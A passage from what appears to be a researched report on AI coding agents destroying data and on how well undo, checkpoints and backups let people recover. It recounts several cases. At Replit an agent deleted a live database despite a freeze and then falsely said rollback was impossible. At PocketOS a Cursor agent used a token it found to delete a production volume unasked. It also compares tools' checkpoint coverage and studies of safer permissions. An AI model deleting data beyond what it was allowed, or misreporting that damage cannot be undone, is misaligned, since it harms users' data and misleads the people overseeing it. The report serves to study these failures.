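Before the accident, Replit had good reason to think its users could recover from one. That May, Replit (2025) had promoted checkpoint previews and a "time travel" feature in a release it described as "all about safety and security". It also told users in its quick-start guide, which The Stack quotes, that a rollback reverts database changes as well as code. Neon, which supplies databases to Replit, describes a rollback that restores an app's code and data together.

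Lemkin's own mistake before the accident was to think that his experiments were separate from real data. SaaStr later wrote that his team had never imagined that the app under development and the live app would share a database. His expectations about rollback had little to do with that mistake.

Afterwards he was also wrong about recovery, because the agent told him that it had destroyed every version of the database and that Replit's rollback didn't cover databases. Lemkin repeated the claim in public, and Analytics India Magazine reported as fact that nobody could reverse the deletion. Then he tried the rollback, and it worked. His posts about the deletion and the successful rollback have the same date, so he probably believed the claim for a day at most. Fortune describes the recovery as manual, presumably because Lemkin started the rollback himself.

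SaaStr accuses the agent of lying and trying to conceal what it had done. IT Brew's *How reversible is an agentic mistake?* (2026) quotes Replit spokesperson Patrick Purvis as saying that it "hallucinated", the usual term for a model confidently stating something false. Masad said this happened because the agent couldn't consult the right internal documentation. The agent claimed to have "panicked", a word a person might use in an apology, but that is very weak evidence of what happened inside the model.

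The right fix depends on why the agent made the false claim. If it lacked information, Replit's change should help, since it makes the agent search the documentation before answering. But the agent may also have made the claim because it was writing a confession, and "I destroyed every version" fits a confession better than "press the restore button" does. In that case, an agent with the right documentation might still overstate the damage when a user is furious with it. This is speculation, but Replit could test it by staging deletions and varying how angrily the user asks about them.

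Replit also began separating the development database from the live one. heise online's *Artificial intelligence* reported that this was in a test phase soon after the accident and was due to reach all users within weeks. The separation keeps the agent's experiments away from real customers. It also changed how recovery works, so customers who still believe Masad's July 2025 description of "a one-click restore for your entire project state" are wrong, though it was accurate when he gave it. Replit's *Data recovery*, from 2026, sets out separate procedures for the two databases. To return a live app and its data to the same moment, the user restores the database, rolls the code back to the matching checkpoint and publishes the app again. The Core plan keeps seven days of history for the live database, and the more expensive plans keep 28.

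An agent can still be wrong about recovery after searching the documentation. Replit also tells users that checkpoints capture "connected databases". An agent that found only that sentence might assure a user that rolling back the app would repair the live data. That would be the opposite of the error Lemkin's agent made, and possibly more dangerous.

Replit's design gave the agent access to the live data, and Lemkin was trying to stop it from changing anything. His accounts don't suggest that he gave it more access because of undo features. Afterwards he told Fortune that he should have challenged the agent's claim. According to heise online, a few days after the accident he also warned people to be completely sure which data an agent can touch.

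### What a false "impossible" can cost

Lemkin lost little because he tried the rollback anyway. Someone who believed the agent could lose much more. For example, the owner of the twelve-person company would lose her customer table if her agent ruined it and she believed the agent's claim that no restore was possible.

She might lose the backup by waiting. If her database were on Replit's Core plan, she could restore it for only seven days, so finding the restore page on the eighth day would be too late. Even within those seven days, a restore would remove more new orders the longer she waited.

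She might also spend 40 hours retyping the table from old invoices. If she then found the backup, loading it could erase new addresses or corrections in the retyped records, so she would have to compare two versions of every record.

Continuing to use an ordinary disk after deleting a file can destroy data that was still recoverable. A deleted file often stays on the disk until the computer reuses the space. Someone who believes the file is gone has no reason to stop working, and each new file they save may overwrite part of the old one.

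Even slight doubt about the agent's claim that recovery is impossible justifies checking it. Trying the restore takes the owner an hour and, if it works, saves her 40 hours of typing, so the attempt is worthwhile if the chance of success is above 1 in 40, or 2.5%. She should accept the agent's claim without trying only if such claims are right more than 97.5% of the time. This assumes that a failed attempt does no damage, so she should restore into a separate copy rather than over the damaged table.

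"Impossible" can also mean several things. The agent may be unable to restore the data while the user can do it with one click, as Lemkin could, or the user may be unable to restore it while the hosting company can. In both cases, an agent that looks for a backup and finds none within its reach would be wrong to report that the data is gone.

### PocketOS and the backups on the same disk

On 24 April 2026, a Cursor agent running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 deleted the live database of PocketOS, which makes software that car rental companies use for bookings, payments and customer records. PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, writes in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* that the agent was doing a routine job in a test environment when it ran into a problem with its login details. It decided to fix the problem by deleting a volume, a virtual disk, at PocketOS's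 hosting company, Railway.

To do so, the agent needed a token, a string of characters that works like a password for programs. It found one in a file unrelated to the job and sent Railway a single delete command. Crane and Railway both quote the command, and both say nobody had told the agent to delete anything.

Crane misjudged how exposed his data was. He had created the token to manage web domains and didn't know that it could also delete disks. He writes that he would never have stored it if he had known. He also seems to have expected more from his backups. Railway kept volume backups in the same volume as the data, so deleting the volume also deleted its backups. Railway's documentation mentioned this, though Crane calls the warning buried. The newest backup he could still find was three months old. "I thought we were protected," he said a few days later in an interview, which Leib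 (2026) quotes in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*.

Railway was also wrong about what could be recovered. Customers who deleted a volume in its dashboard, the web page where they manage their systems, could recover it for 48 hours, but the API, which programs use to send Railway commands, deleted volumes immediately. When Crane reported the loss, Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, replied, "That 1000% shouldn't be possible." He apparently didn't know that one of his company's delete commands had no undo. A customer, sungkhum, later asked about this on Railway's forum, in *Any changes to protect database backups from volume delete?*, and a Railway employee confirmed that the grace period had existed for some time but didn't apply to the command the agent used.

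The agent's belief is harder to establish. When Crane asked for an explanation, it wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the test environment and hadn't checked. This is plausible and fits what the agent did. But in the same reply, it called deleting a database volume "the most destructive, irreversible action possible". If it had believed that before acting, the deletion would be hard to explain. More likely, it came up with this judgement afterwards to suit the confession it was writing, and the judgement turned out to be wrong about this deletion.

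By Saturday, Crane believed three months of data were gone. PocketOS restored the old backup, and he spent the day helping customers reconstruct bookings from payment records, calendars and confirmation emails. Some newer customers were still paying for the service but had no account in the restored database. More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still couldn't tell him whether it could recover anything. Crane guessed that Railway either couldn't recover the data or had no proper way to do it and was trying to build one.

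Both guesses were wrong. On Sunday, Crane announced that Railway had recovered the data. Leib reports that this took Railway about 30 minutes once Cooper and Crane were in contact. The recovery was quick, but finding out that it was possible took most of the weekend. Crane later praised Cooper for stepping in "the moment he found out", which is difficult to reconcile with Crane's earlier post. In that post, Crane says he alerted Cooper within ten minutes of discovering the deletion, and he quotes the reply.

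In Railway's blog post *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab explains that Railway keeps "disaster backups" at another site whether or not a customer has set up backups. He adds that the agent's command made the backups look unavailable on the customer's screen, so it was reasonable for Crane to believe his recent backups were gone. Abdelwahab writes that the customer got all the data back, and Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026) describes the recovery as apparently complete. It is unclear from the public statements whether the data came from the ordinary backups or the disaster backups.

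The two sides also disagree about the token. Crane wrote that every Railway token gives its holder full control. Abdelwahab lists narrower kinds, including tokens for a single project, and says Crane's was the broadest available. But he concedes that Railway's process for creating tokens didn't make the choice obvious and that the easiest route produced a token with more access than the work required. Both accounts can be largely true, since for a customer who doesn't know about the narrower tokens, it is much as if they weren't available.

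Part of the weekend's rebuilding turned out to be unnecessary, though some of it was useful because people were arriving at rental counters on Saturday morning and the staff needed to know who they were. But anything that PocketOS's customers entered in the old copy would then have had to be merged with Friday's database. If Railway had said on Friday evening that it had another copy, PocketOS could have recorded the weekend's bookings separately and waited.

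The belief also spread beyond PocketOS. Jacobs (2026), in *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database*, reported that the three months of data were permanently lost. A researcher who relied on the first reports would have recorded an unrecoverable accident, and would have had to look again on Monday to learn that the data had been restored. Public reports like the 290 that Zhong and colleagues collected could therefore overstate permanent losses even when everyone reports honestly, because people write about an accident while it is still unfolding.

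Railway responded by extending undo. Its *Changelog #0288* (2026) announced that volumes deleted through the API would now also remain recoverable for 48 hours. Abdelwahab says the company also delayed deleting the backups, and a Railway reply in the forum thread *What are best practices for backing up the production data?* mentions work on separating backups from volumes altogether. Crane had also asked for destructive commands to require a confirmation that an agent can't complete by itself.

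Crane never meant to give the agent this access, so faith in backups can't have persuaded him to do it. The agent took a token he had left within its reach. He might have been more careful about stray tokens if he had known how weak his backups were, but the reason he gives is that he thought this one was harmless.

### A successful recovery that misled another customer

Railway's account of the rescue led another customer to expect too much. The customer ran a children's science education business and had just lost its bookings, customer details and financial records, according to docrocket-mad's forum thread, *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*. The command in the title removes a group of database tables and everything that depends on them. The dashboard listed no backups. Nothing in the thread suggests that an agent was involved.

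The first reply was that Railway could do nothing without the customer's own backups. The customer then cited Abdelwahab's post, pointed out that Railway keeps disaster backups for everyone, and asked for the same check that had saved PocketOS. The answer was that the accidents differed. In the PocketOS case, the Cursor agent had deleted a disk, which Railway treats as an event in its own infrastructure. In this case, the disk was intact, the database had correctly carried out a valid command, and Railway could not reverse individual database commands.

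The customer accepted this but wrote that the post had "arguably created the impression that Railway protects against more than it does". That seems fair, because a reader could easily conclude that the backups covered almost anything. Abdelwahab gives hardware failure, natural disaster and the loss of a data centre as reasons for the disaster backups. Deletion by an agent isn't on that list either, yet Railway had just recovered from such a deletion. He also writes that Railway's philosophy has always been to make every action undoable.

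The order of the messages doesn't support counting this as risk compensation, even though Railway had advertised its recovery system and the customer then had an accident without a backup. About 20 minutes after the accident, the customer first asked whether there was any way to recover, and mentioned the blog post only after the first refusal. The post shaped what the customer expected from Railway's support staff, but it may not have affected how carefully anyone worked that morning.

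The customer had copied the database's files before restarting anything and was trying to reconstruct the tables from its log of changes. Someone who had confidently waited for Railway to restore everything might not have taken these steps.

### The missing television season

In October 2026 the Swedish broadcaster TV4 postponed a season of the reality show *The Challenge Sverige* from 22 November to 2027 because the edited episodes had disappeared. The newspaper Aftonbladet, citing anonymous sources, reported that the production company, Mastiff, had given an AI agent access to its server and that the agent had deleted the finished season. TechRadar's *Rogue AI agent reportedly deletes full season of Swedish TV show* quotes Aftonbladet's estimate that several hundred days of work were lost.

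TV4 gives a different account of the cause. The Insider's *ИИ-агент удалил смонтированный сезон шведского реалити-шоу The Challenge* reports that TV4 first spoke of a technical failure and knew nothing about an AI agent. Later that day, its programme director, Mia Lindqvist, said that this was not a case of an AI agent acting independently. TV4 then announced that its investigation had found the cause to be "the human factor" at Mastiff, not AI. Mastiff's chief executive declined to comment.

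News outlets disagree about how much TV4 denied. According to Observator News' *Un sezon întreg al unui reality-show, pierdut înainte de premieră*, Lindqvist rejected the claim about the agent as untrue. Digital Trends' *A TV show's entire season was reportedly erased by an AI agent* says that she did not entirely rule out AI involvement. Her statement about independent action would be accurate if an employee had told an agent to clear space and approved the wrong command, or if no agent had been used on the server at all. TV4 hasn't published the investigation, and Aftonbladet's sources are anonymous, so the agent's role remains an allegation.

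There is better evidence that the backup failed. Lindqvist named this as the main problem, and TV4 has said that the season needs editing again from the beginning. The raw footage survived, as Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show's entire edit weeks before release* also reports. Mastiff can therefore still make the programme, but it has to repeat the most laborious part of the work.

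Mastiff presumably expected its backup system to work, so somebody there was probably wrong about recovery until the day they needed it. That is true whoever deleted the files, but who did it matters for the argument about permissions. The incident would count as risk compensation only if an agent was on the server and a manager had allowed it there because of the backups. The agent's presence is disputed, and there is no public report of a manager allowing it for that reason.

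### Mistakes about the target, the drive and the agent

Fortune (2026) reports an accident caused by a different kind of mistake. The engineer Alexey Grigorev was using Claude Code to update a website when it destroyed the live system, including a database with years of course data. Because of a setup mistake on a new laptop, the automation misidentified what was real and what it could safely delete, so a clean-up meant to remove duplicates removed the originals.

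Grigorev got the data back with help from support staff at AWS, Amazon's cloud business. As with PocketOS, the recovery depended on the hosting company. Relying on the host would fail Waghmare and Sufi's second requirement for exact restoration, that someone can write the old state back without outside help. An owner can't assume that her provider will have a copy or that its staff will answer on a Friday night.

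He did give the agent a great deal of freedom. He wrote that he had "over-relied on the AI agent" by letting it make and execute the changes from start to finish. He was admitting that he reviewed too little because he trusted the agent not to make mistakes. An undo feature would explain the freedom he gave it only if he had expected a backup to reverse any mistake.

A user of Antigravity, Google's coding tool, asked its agent to clear a cache, a store of temporary files. The agent was in "turbo mode", in which it runs commands without asking, and it wiped an entire drive. Tom's Hardware reports that the agent then suggested that the user stop using the drive, try recovery software and perhaps hire a professional. This was sound advice, so agents don't always misjudge recovery after an accident, but the software failed to recover any pictures, videos or other media. The user warned others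 to avoid turbo mode, at least at first. They had not expected Google to release a tool that could make such a mistake, so this was another case of a user trusting the product to avoid damage.

A less certain case involves Railway's built-in agent. In *Volume Removal By Integrated AI Agent*, johanstivenrengifo says that he asked the agent to analyse a connection error and that it deleted the database and its disk, then set up an empty replacement. When the agent tried to reverse this, it had made no backup to restore from. According to Abdelwahab, Railway's agent holds every destructive change for the user to review. If so, either the user approved the deletion without understanding it, the safeguard failed, or the disk was never gone. The user later marked the thread as solved without explaining how, so this is weak evidence of a permanent loss. It is slightly better evidence that an agent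 can start replacing a database before checking whether it could restore the old one.

### Whether undo led anyone to grant access

These cases show that users, companies and agents can be wrong about recovery. They would show risk compensation only if someone had granted access or reviewed less because of undo, and no one in these cases says that happened.

Their silence is only weak evidence that it didn't happen. Someone who has just lost a database has little reason to volunteer that a restore button made them careless, and Crane was already consulting lawyers when he wrote his post. But he devoted much of that post to the gap between what the vendors had promised and what they delivered. He didn't say that he had given the agent more freedom because they told him he had backups, though this would have strengthened his complaint considerably.

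In the clearest cases, people exposed their data because they were wrong about what the agent could reach. Lemkin thought the agent was working away from the live database, and Crane thought his token could only manage domains. A better understanding of their backups would not have changed either agent's access, but it would have spared Crane much of the weekend's rebuilding and Lemkin the scare.

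Railway's new grace period could produce a clearer example of risk compensation. A customer might read that deleted volumes now stay recoverable for 48 hours and decide that it is safe to give an agent a token with full access. If the agent then deleted the tables inside the database but not the volume itself, the grace period wouldn't apply, and the customer would be in the same position as the science education business.

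| Case | Belief about recovery before | Belief after the damage | What was true | Access granted because of undo? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replit, July 2025 | Replit expected rollback to work; Lemkin's view is unclear | The agent told Lemkin that rollback was impossible | Rollback worked | No sign of it; Lemkin had ordered a freeze |
| PocketOS, April 2026 | Crane thought he was protected; Cooper thought such a deletion impossible | Crane thought three months of data had gone | Railway recovered the data within about two days | No; the agent found a token he hadn't meant to give it |
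| Dropped tables on Railway, 2026 | Unknown | The customer hoped Railway's disaster backups would help | They didn't cover commands inside the database | No sign of it; the thread mentions no agent |
| *The Challenge Sverige*, October 2026 | Mastiff presumably expected its backup to work | TV4 said the editing must start again | The backup failed; the raw footage survived | Unknown; TV4 disputes that an agent was responsible |
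| Grigorev and Claude Code | Unknown | Unknown | He recovered the data with help from AWS | No sign of it; he blamed his reliance on the agent |
| Antigravity's wiped drive | Unknown | The agent suggested recovery software or a professional | The software recovered no media files | No sign of it; the user had trusted Google's product |
| Railway's built-in agent | Unknown | The agent found no backup to restore | Unclear; the user marked the thread as solved | No sign of it |

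## Tests of what undo restores

In the incidents above, people found out what they could recover only after they had lost data. Researchers can find out in advance by deliberately damaging test data and trying to restore it. Waghmare and Sufi did this with text files, Git projects, a small database and unfinished drafts in web browsers. Several of the undo methods they tried removed the agent's change but also destroyed work done afterwards.

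### What a full restore requires

Waghmare and Sufi define restoration as exact only if there is a full record of the earlier state, that state can be written back without help, and no outsider has seen, received or acted on the change. An audit log that lists the old value of every field an agent changed would count as a full record. But the database's owner may be unable to write those values back herself, and her customers may already have acted on the wrong values.

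A company that labels its own tools could easily overestimate how many meet these requirements. Waghmare and Sufi drafted labels for 536 tools that agents can call and marked 31 as exactly restorable. When Sufi reviewed those 31 with an AI's help, he kept the label for one and rated the other 30 as harder to reverse. He and the AI disagreed with the draft about, among other things, whether outsiders might notice a change and who could reverse it. Sufi approved most of the AI's suggestions in batches, so his ratings are weak evidence about any particular tool.

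In practice, the backup also has to survive the mistake, which it may not do if it is on the same disk as the data, as at PocketOS. The restore must preserve later work too, which the definition of exact restoration doesn't require. A restore that returns a file to its state at noon is exact even if it erases improvements a colleague made that afternoon.

Undo works only if all five conditions hold. If each held after 95% of mistakes, independently of the others, undo would work after only about 77% of them (0.95⁵). For undo to reach the 98.9% that the earlier cost model required for skipping review, each condition would have to hold after about 99.8% of mistakes. In practice, failures probably overlap, so if each condition held 95% of the time, undo would work after somewhat more than 77% of mistakes.

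### Undoing an edit after a colleague has changed the file

Suppose the owner of the twelve-person company asks an agent to tidy up her terms of sale.

1. The document gives customers 30 days to return goods and promises delivery in five days.
2. The agent's software saves a copy, and the agent then changes the 30 days to 3 by mistake.
3. A colleague opens the document and corrects the delivery time to seven days.
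4. The owner notices the mistake about returns and presses undo.

The result depends on how the undo works:

| Undo method | Time to return goods | Delivery time |
|---|---|---|
| None yet | 3 days (wrong) | 7 days (right) |
| Put back the whole saved file | 30 days (right) | 5 days (wrong) |
| Put it back only if nobody has changed the file since | 3 days (wrong) | 7 days (right) |
| Three-way merge | 30 days (right) | 7 days (right) |

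A three-way merge compares the saved copy, the file as the agent left it and the current file. Comparing the saved copy with the agent's version shows what the agent changed, and comparing the agent's version with the current file shows what the colleague changed. Since the two changes are in different paragraphs, the program can reverse the agent's and keep the colleague's.

Waghmare and Sufi tested these three methods on four versions of a small text file, which differed in characters and line endings. Putting back the whole file erased the later edit in all eight tests that included one. The cautious method preserved the later edit all eight times but left the agent's change in place. The merge produced the right file in the four tests where the edits were in separate paragraphs. When both edits were on the same line, it stopped and left the file unchanged.

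Stopping is sensible because the program can't determine what the colleague would have written without the agent's mistake. If she had changed "3 days" to "3 working days", the right correction might be "30 days" or "30 working days", and a person has to decide.

A merge can also restore the right text and leave the document inconsistent. If the colleague had instead added a sentence to the delivery paragraph saying that the three-day limit doesn't apply to faulty goods, the merge would have restored the 30 days and left her sentence referring to a limit that no longer existed. The tests would not have caught this because they measured only whether the right text came back.

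### Git and database tests

Waghmare and Sufi also tested six tools that agents can call through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to software. They tried each of 16 situations with two pieces of text, then repeated the whole set and got the same results.

One tool makes a Git commit, which adds a set of changes to the project's history. Its documented undo is a soft reset, which moves the history back a step without touching the files. This worked for an ordinary commit, but only partly for one that completed a merge, which combines two lines of work. While a merge is in progress, Git keeps markers that record it. After the soft reset, the files and history were as they had been before the commit, but the markers were not restored. Committing again would then create an ordinary commit, and Git would have no record that the other line of work was already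 included.

The result was worse when another contributor had committed after the agent. The soft reset removes the latest commit, so it removed the contributor's commit from the history and kept the agent's. The contributor's file was still on disk, but an owner who pressed undo without looking would think she had reversed the agent's work. The program avoided this problem when it first checked whether the agent's commit was still the latest and refused to reset if it wasn't.

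The database tests used SQLite, a database program that keeps all its data in one file. If an agent creates a table and someone then adds a row to it, undoing the agent's action by deleting the table also deletes that row. The database then matches its original state, so a test that checked only for that match would pass. A point-in-time restore can lose later work in the same way. A recovery test should therefore include legitimate work done after the mistake and check that it survives.

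Another tool changes existing rows and makes each change permanent before returning a result to the agent. The database's own rollback command could not undo these changes because no transaction was still open. GoEX's versioning mode avoids this problem.

Saving the old values and writing them back conditionally did work. Suppose an agent changes a customer's phone number. The undo command restores the old number only if the record still contains the number the agent wrote. If a colleague has since entered a third number, the command finds no matching record and changes nothing. In the tests, this restored the right value when nobody else had edited the row and preserved the newer value when somebody had. It would work well for the phone numbers in the tidying job, provided the software saved every old number before the agent began.

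### Drafts in closed browser tabs

Some agents use a web browser on the user's behalf and may close a tab that contains an unfinished message. Waghmare and Sufi tested five kinds of draft in Chromium (the open-source basis of Google's Chrome), Firefox and Safari. They closed each tab and tried to recover the text by opening the page's address again or with the browser's command for reopening a closed tab.

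| Draft | Open the address again, any browser | Reopen the tab, Chromium or Firefox | Reopen the tab, Safari |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text box, nothing saved | Lost | Recovered | Lost |
| Plain text box, saved in the tab's temporary storage | Lost | Recovered | Lost |
| Plain text box, saved on the computer after every change | Recovered | Recovered | Recovered |
| Plain text box, only the first edit saved | First edit only | Recovered | First edit only |
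| Editor with formatting, nothing saved | Lost | Lost | Lost |

Whether closing a tab is reversible therefore depends on how the website saves text and how the user tries to recover it. A permission rule that treats "close tab" as always safe or always irreversible would be wrong on some sites. The table doesn't show that Safari is worse at recovery, because the researchers operated Safari through its normal windows and controlled the other two browsers with automated tools.

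These experiments are small and artificial. Waghmare and Sufi made up the data, ran everything on a local computer and chose situations that would test particular claims about undo. One clear counterexample is enough to disprove a claim such as "a soft reset reverses a commit", but the experiments can't show how often undo fails in ordinary work. Running the same program twice on the same file adds little independent evidence. The later edits always came after the agent's edit and before the restore, so the experiments didn't test what happens when someone is typing during a restore, as people in a real office may be.

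The merges and conditional updates were also part of the test set-up, and the labelling software that Waghmare and Sufi have released does not include them. A company that installed the software would still have to build the recovery itself.

### What coding agents' checkpoints cover

Some commercial coding agents save only the files that their editing tools change, so undo leaves most of the user's work alone but can miss damage done by other means. Others save the whole project, so undo can reverse more damage but can also erase the user's later edits.

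GitHub recently switched Copilot CLI from saving the whole project to saving individual files. As of June 2026, its rewind feature reversed changes made by shell commands, but it also deleted any new files and the user's later edits. In August, GitHub (2026) announced a version that works without Git and preserves later edits. It skips any file whose contents no longer match what Copilot last wrote, much like the cautious method in the file tests.

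Skipping a file keeps both the user's edit and Copilot's mistake. Suppose Copilot renames a function in ten files and the user then edits one of them. Rewinding would restore the old name in nine files and leave the new one in the tenth. That combination never existed, and the code probably won't run. Copilot does report which files it skipped, so an attentive user could fix the tenth by hand.

GitHub's page on rolling back changes also contradicts itself. The main text describes the new behaviour, but a warning box still says that rewinding restores the entire workspace and reverses manual edits and the effects of shell commands. Even a careful reader therefore can't tell from the page whether rewinding will reverse a shell command.

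Anthropic warns that rewinding in Claude Code doesn't reverse changes made by shell commands, or most edits by subagents, which are extra agents that the main one starts to handle part of a job. Anthropic's *Rewind file changes with checkpointing*, which covers agents that developers build themselves, lists the three editing tools whose changes checkpointing saves. An agent can often make the same change with an editing tool or a shell command, for example by using `sed` to replace a word. Whether the user can undo the change may depend on which one the agent chose without telling her.

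Kiro, a coding tool from Amazon, also saves only what its built-in tools change. According to Kiro's documentation, restoring one of those files erases any edits the user has since made to it by hand. So to protect later work, software that saves individual files also has to check whether anyone has changed them since the agent did.

Gemini CLI, Google's terminal agent, saves the whole project instead. According to Google's *Checkpointing*, it does so when the user approves a tool that changes files, and a restore returns every project file to its state at that point. Tabnine's command-line tool also restores everything, but it makes no new checkpoint before a shell command. If the last file edit was at 2:00 and a shell command deletes a folder at 5:00, the user can get the folder back only by undoing every other change made since 2:00.

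Cline's checkpoints capture the effects of shell commands on the project and include files that the user's Git repository ignores. The Hermes agent from Nous Research can take a snapshot before a terminal command, and users can choose whether a restore keeps or overwrites their own edits. Docker Agent saves its working folder as it goes. Docker's *Snapshots* notes that the feature affects only files on disk.

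| Tool | What a checkpoint saves | What it misses or overwrites |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Files changed by its own editing tools | Misses shell commands, most subagents' edits and linked files |
| Copilot CLI | Files that Copilot changed | Misses files over 10 MB and any turn that changes more than 500 files |
| Kiro | Files changed by its built-in tools | Misses shell commands; can overwrite later edits to the same file |
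| Gemini CLI | All project files, when the user approves a file change | Overwrites later changes to any project file |
| Tabnine's command-line tool | Project files, when a file-editing tool runs | Makes no checkpoint before shell commands or in YOLO mode |
| Cline | Project files, after every tool use | Misses a database on another machine |
| Hermes | Project files, including before terminal commands | Saves nothing unless the user turns checkpoints on |
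| Docker Agent | Files in its working folder | Misses new files over 2 MiB |
| Replit | Code, files, conversation and the development database | Needs a separate restore for the live database |

Cursor's coverage is less clear. In July 2025, its documentation said that checkpoints tracked the agent's changes but not manual edits, and according to a reply in the 2026 forum thread *Cursor 3*, they still work as before. In another thread, *Incomplete rollback to the checkpoint when working with subagents*, a user of a pre-release version reports that restoring a checkpoint reversed the main agent's edits but not those of its subagents. This is a single unconfirmed report, but it matches the limit Anthropic documents for its own product.

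Most of these tools also don't cover files outside the project folder. Kiro's command-line version tracks only files in the working directory, and Docker limits its snapshots in the same way. This is a serious gap because the damage in Zhong and colleagues' reports often reached beyond the project folder.

Checkpoints expire, too. Claude Code keeps the 100 most recent checkpoints in a session and by default deletes the session's saved files about 30 days after the last checkpoint. Tabnine deletes its checkpoints when the user starts a new session. On Replit, moving from the Pro plan to the cheaper Core plan cuts the live database's history from 28 days to 7, and a customer might not realize that changing plans affects her backups.

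Replit makes it easier to recover from a bad restore, because users who roll a project back can roll forward again to a later checkpoint. This makes trying a restore much less risky, which helps when nobody is sure what it will do.

A gap in the list of changes can be worse than a gap in the backup, because it may stop people from noticing the damage. In Microsoft's code editor, VS Code, the user can keep or undo each of an agent's edits. Microsoft's *Review and revert agent changes* says that the list of edits omits changes made by terminal commands and scripts, and advises checking for those separately. A user who approves every item on the list might reasonably think she has reviewed everything the agent did. Post-facto validation depends on her seeing the whole result, so this omission undermines it even if the backup is perfect.

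### Why resetting the agent doesn't reverse a payment

All these checkpoints save files or conversations, and Replit's can also save a database. Restoring a checkpoint can't bring back money or unsend a message. *Revisable by Design* (Zhai, Li and Wang, 2026) explains why by distinguishing an agent's epistemic state from the state of the world. The epistemic state is what the agent has in its context, including instructions, notes and the results of earlier actions. It is stored text, so software can always cut it back to an earlier point. The state of the world includes everything the agent has changed outside itself, and software can reverse only some of those changes.

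Because of this separation, a reset can lead to a double payment. If an agent pays a supplier at step 12 and the user then resets the conversation to step 8, the bank still has a record of the payment but the agent doesn't, so the agent may pay again. Resetting only the agent can therefore leave the user worse off than doing nothing. The AgentRewind experiments also showed this when the system reset the agent's record but not its files.

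Users can create this mismatch by accident. If Claude Code made all its changes through shell commands, its rewind menu offers to restore the conversation but not the code. If the user accepts, the changed files remain, but the agent has no record of changing them.

*Always-On Agents* argues that payments, bookings and other outside commitments must remain traceable to the records that authorised them. A reset that deletes those records breaks the link. The survey counts 27 works with a rollback mechanism out of 435, but it does not claim to cover the whole field, so the count is only a rough guide to how little research there is on recovery.

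Zhai and colleagues sort actions into four classes: those that change nothing, such as reading a file, those that can be exactly reversed, those that a compensating action can offset, and those that are irreversible. They put sending an email in the third class, because the agent can send a correction. Waghmare and Sufi treat deliberately sending content to an outsider as irreversible, because the recipient may have read it. A correction is enough for a wrong meeting time but not for a list of salaries sent to the whole staff, so the class has to depend on what the email says as well as on the tool that sends it.

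Their definition of a reversible action also needs a condition. If *a* is the agent's action and *a*⁻¹ is its undo, then doing *a* followed by *a*⁻¹ should leave everything as it was. But if a coworker does *b* in between, the undo is safe only if *a*, *b*, *a*⁻¹ leaves the same result as *b* alone. Zhai and colleagues give creating and deleting a file as an example of an exactly reversible pair. If a coworker has written three pages in the new file, deleting it is no longer harmless, just as deleting the new SQLite table was not harmless once it held someone's row.

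They use the four classes to decide how far back an agent should go when a user changes her mind during a job. Suppose the agent has booked a venue for Friday at step 6 and sent invitations at step 9, and the user then moves the event to Saturday. The agent looks for the earliest action that conflicts with the new date and can't be exactly reversed, which is the booking. It resets its context to the end of step 5, keeping the work from the first five steps, then cancels the venue for a fee, sends corrections and continues.

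In 1,008 runs with the model DeepSeek-V3, this worked about as well as restarting the whole job and threw away about one fifteenth as many completed steps. The experiment supports the rule for choosing where to restart. It doesn't test whether a company could label its real tools correctly, because the tools were simulated and the researchers had labelled each one in advance.

Zhai and colleagues also use the share of a job's tools that are reversible to try to predict how hard the job will be to revise. If one of an agent's four tools sends email and three only read or edit files, their formula implies that at least 10 of every 40 actions will be hard or impossible to reverse. That holds only if the agent uses the email tool for at least a quarter of its actions. It might instead read files 39 times and send one email. Anthropic's estimate that 0.8% of agents' actions appear irreversible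 suggests that such uneven use is common. An operator would learn more by counting how often the agent uses each tool.

Their central claim is that better planning or a better model can't make an action easier to reverse once the agent has taken it. That is true of a settled payment, although a better model might not have made the wrong payment. They suggest changing the tools, for example by adding a way to cancel an action or by leaving irreversible steps until later. If an agent puts payments in a queue that the bank processes at five o'clock, the owner can cancel a mistaken one before then, without a backup or anyone else's help.

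## Permission rules that depend on proven recovery

An undo feature justifies looser permissions only for the mistakes it can repair. Several research systems therefore let an agent act alone when someone can hold back or reverse a mistake. Otherwise, they require a person's approval or refuse the action.

### Holding changes back until a person accepts them

YoloFS assumes that users can judge what a command did to their files more easily than they can judge the command itself. At the end of a session, the user sees a list of every file the agent added, modified, renamed or deleted, and then commits or discards the changes. The list includes files outside the project and changes made by any command, so YoloFS avoids the main gap in checkpoints that save only the edits an agent makes with its own tools.

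By default, YoloFS also takes a snapshot after each command and shows the agent which files the command changed. If the agent sees damage, it can return to the previous snapshot and try another approach. YoloFS keeps the abandoned changes, so the user can examine them later and the agent can restore them if going back was a mistake.

Undo doesn't help once an agent has read a secret, so YoloFS asks the user before sensitive reads. Each folder has a rule, such as allow, ask, read-only or deny, and the user can change it during the session but the agent can't. In an example from Zhong and colleagues, an agent builds a project with a malicious component that tries to read the user's SSH key, a file that works like a password. An ordinary prompt would show a harmless-looking build command, but YoloFS shows the attempt to read the key, which the user can refuse.

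To test self-correction, the researchers gave Claude Code 11 tasks in which a routine command secretly deleted or overwrote files. Without YoloFS, the agent let the damage happen in ten tasks and asked the user in the other. With YoloFS, it noticed and reversed the damage in eight tasks without being told to look for it. It left the damage in the remaining three for the user to catch. In one of these, a deployment script deleted the source folder after copying it, and in the other two, a program reset the project's settings.

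The test projects contained only 10 to 41 lines of code, so an unexpected deletion was easy to spot. An agent might miss the same deletion among hundreds of legitimate changes.

The researchers also ran 112 routine tasks, each a single operation such as copying a file.

| Set-up | User interactions per task | Tasks completed correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code with YoloFS | 0.4 | 99% |
| Claude Code alone | 0.9 | 98% |
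| Codex | 0.4 | 100% |
| Copilot CLI | 1.3 | 96% |
| Gemini CLI | 2.2 | 75% |

Most of the reduction in interruptions came from work inside the project, where YoloFS never interrupted the user and Claude Code on its own interrupted 0.8 times per task. Codex interrupted just as rarely without staging anything, because it runs commands in a sandbox and asks only when a command needs to leave the sandbox. But Codex changes project files directly, whereas YoloFS lets the user reject the changes afterwards.

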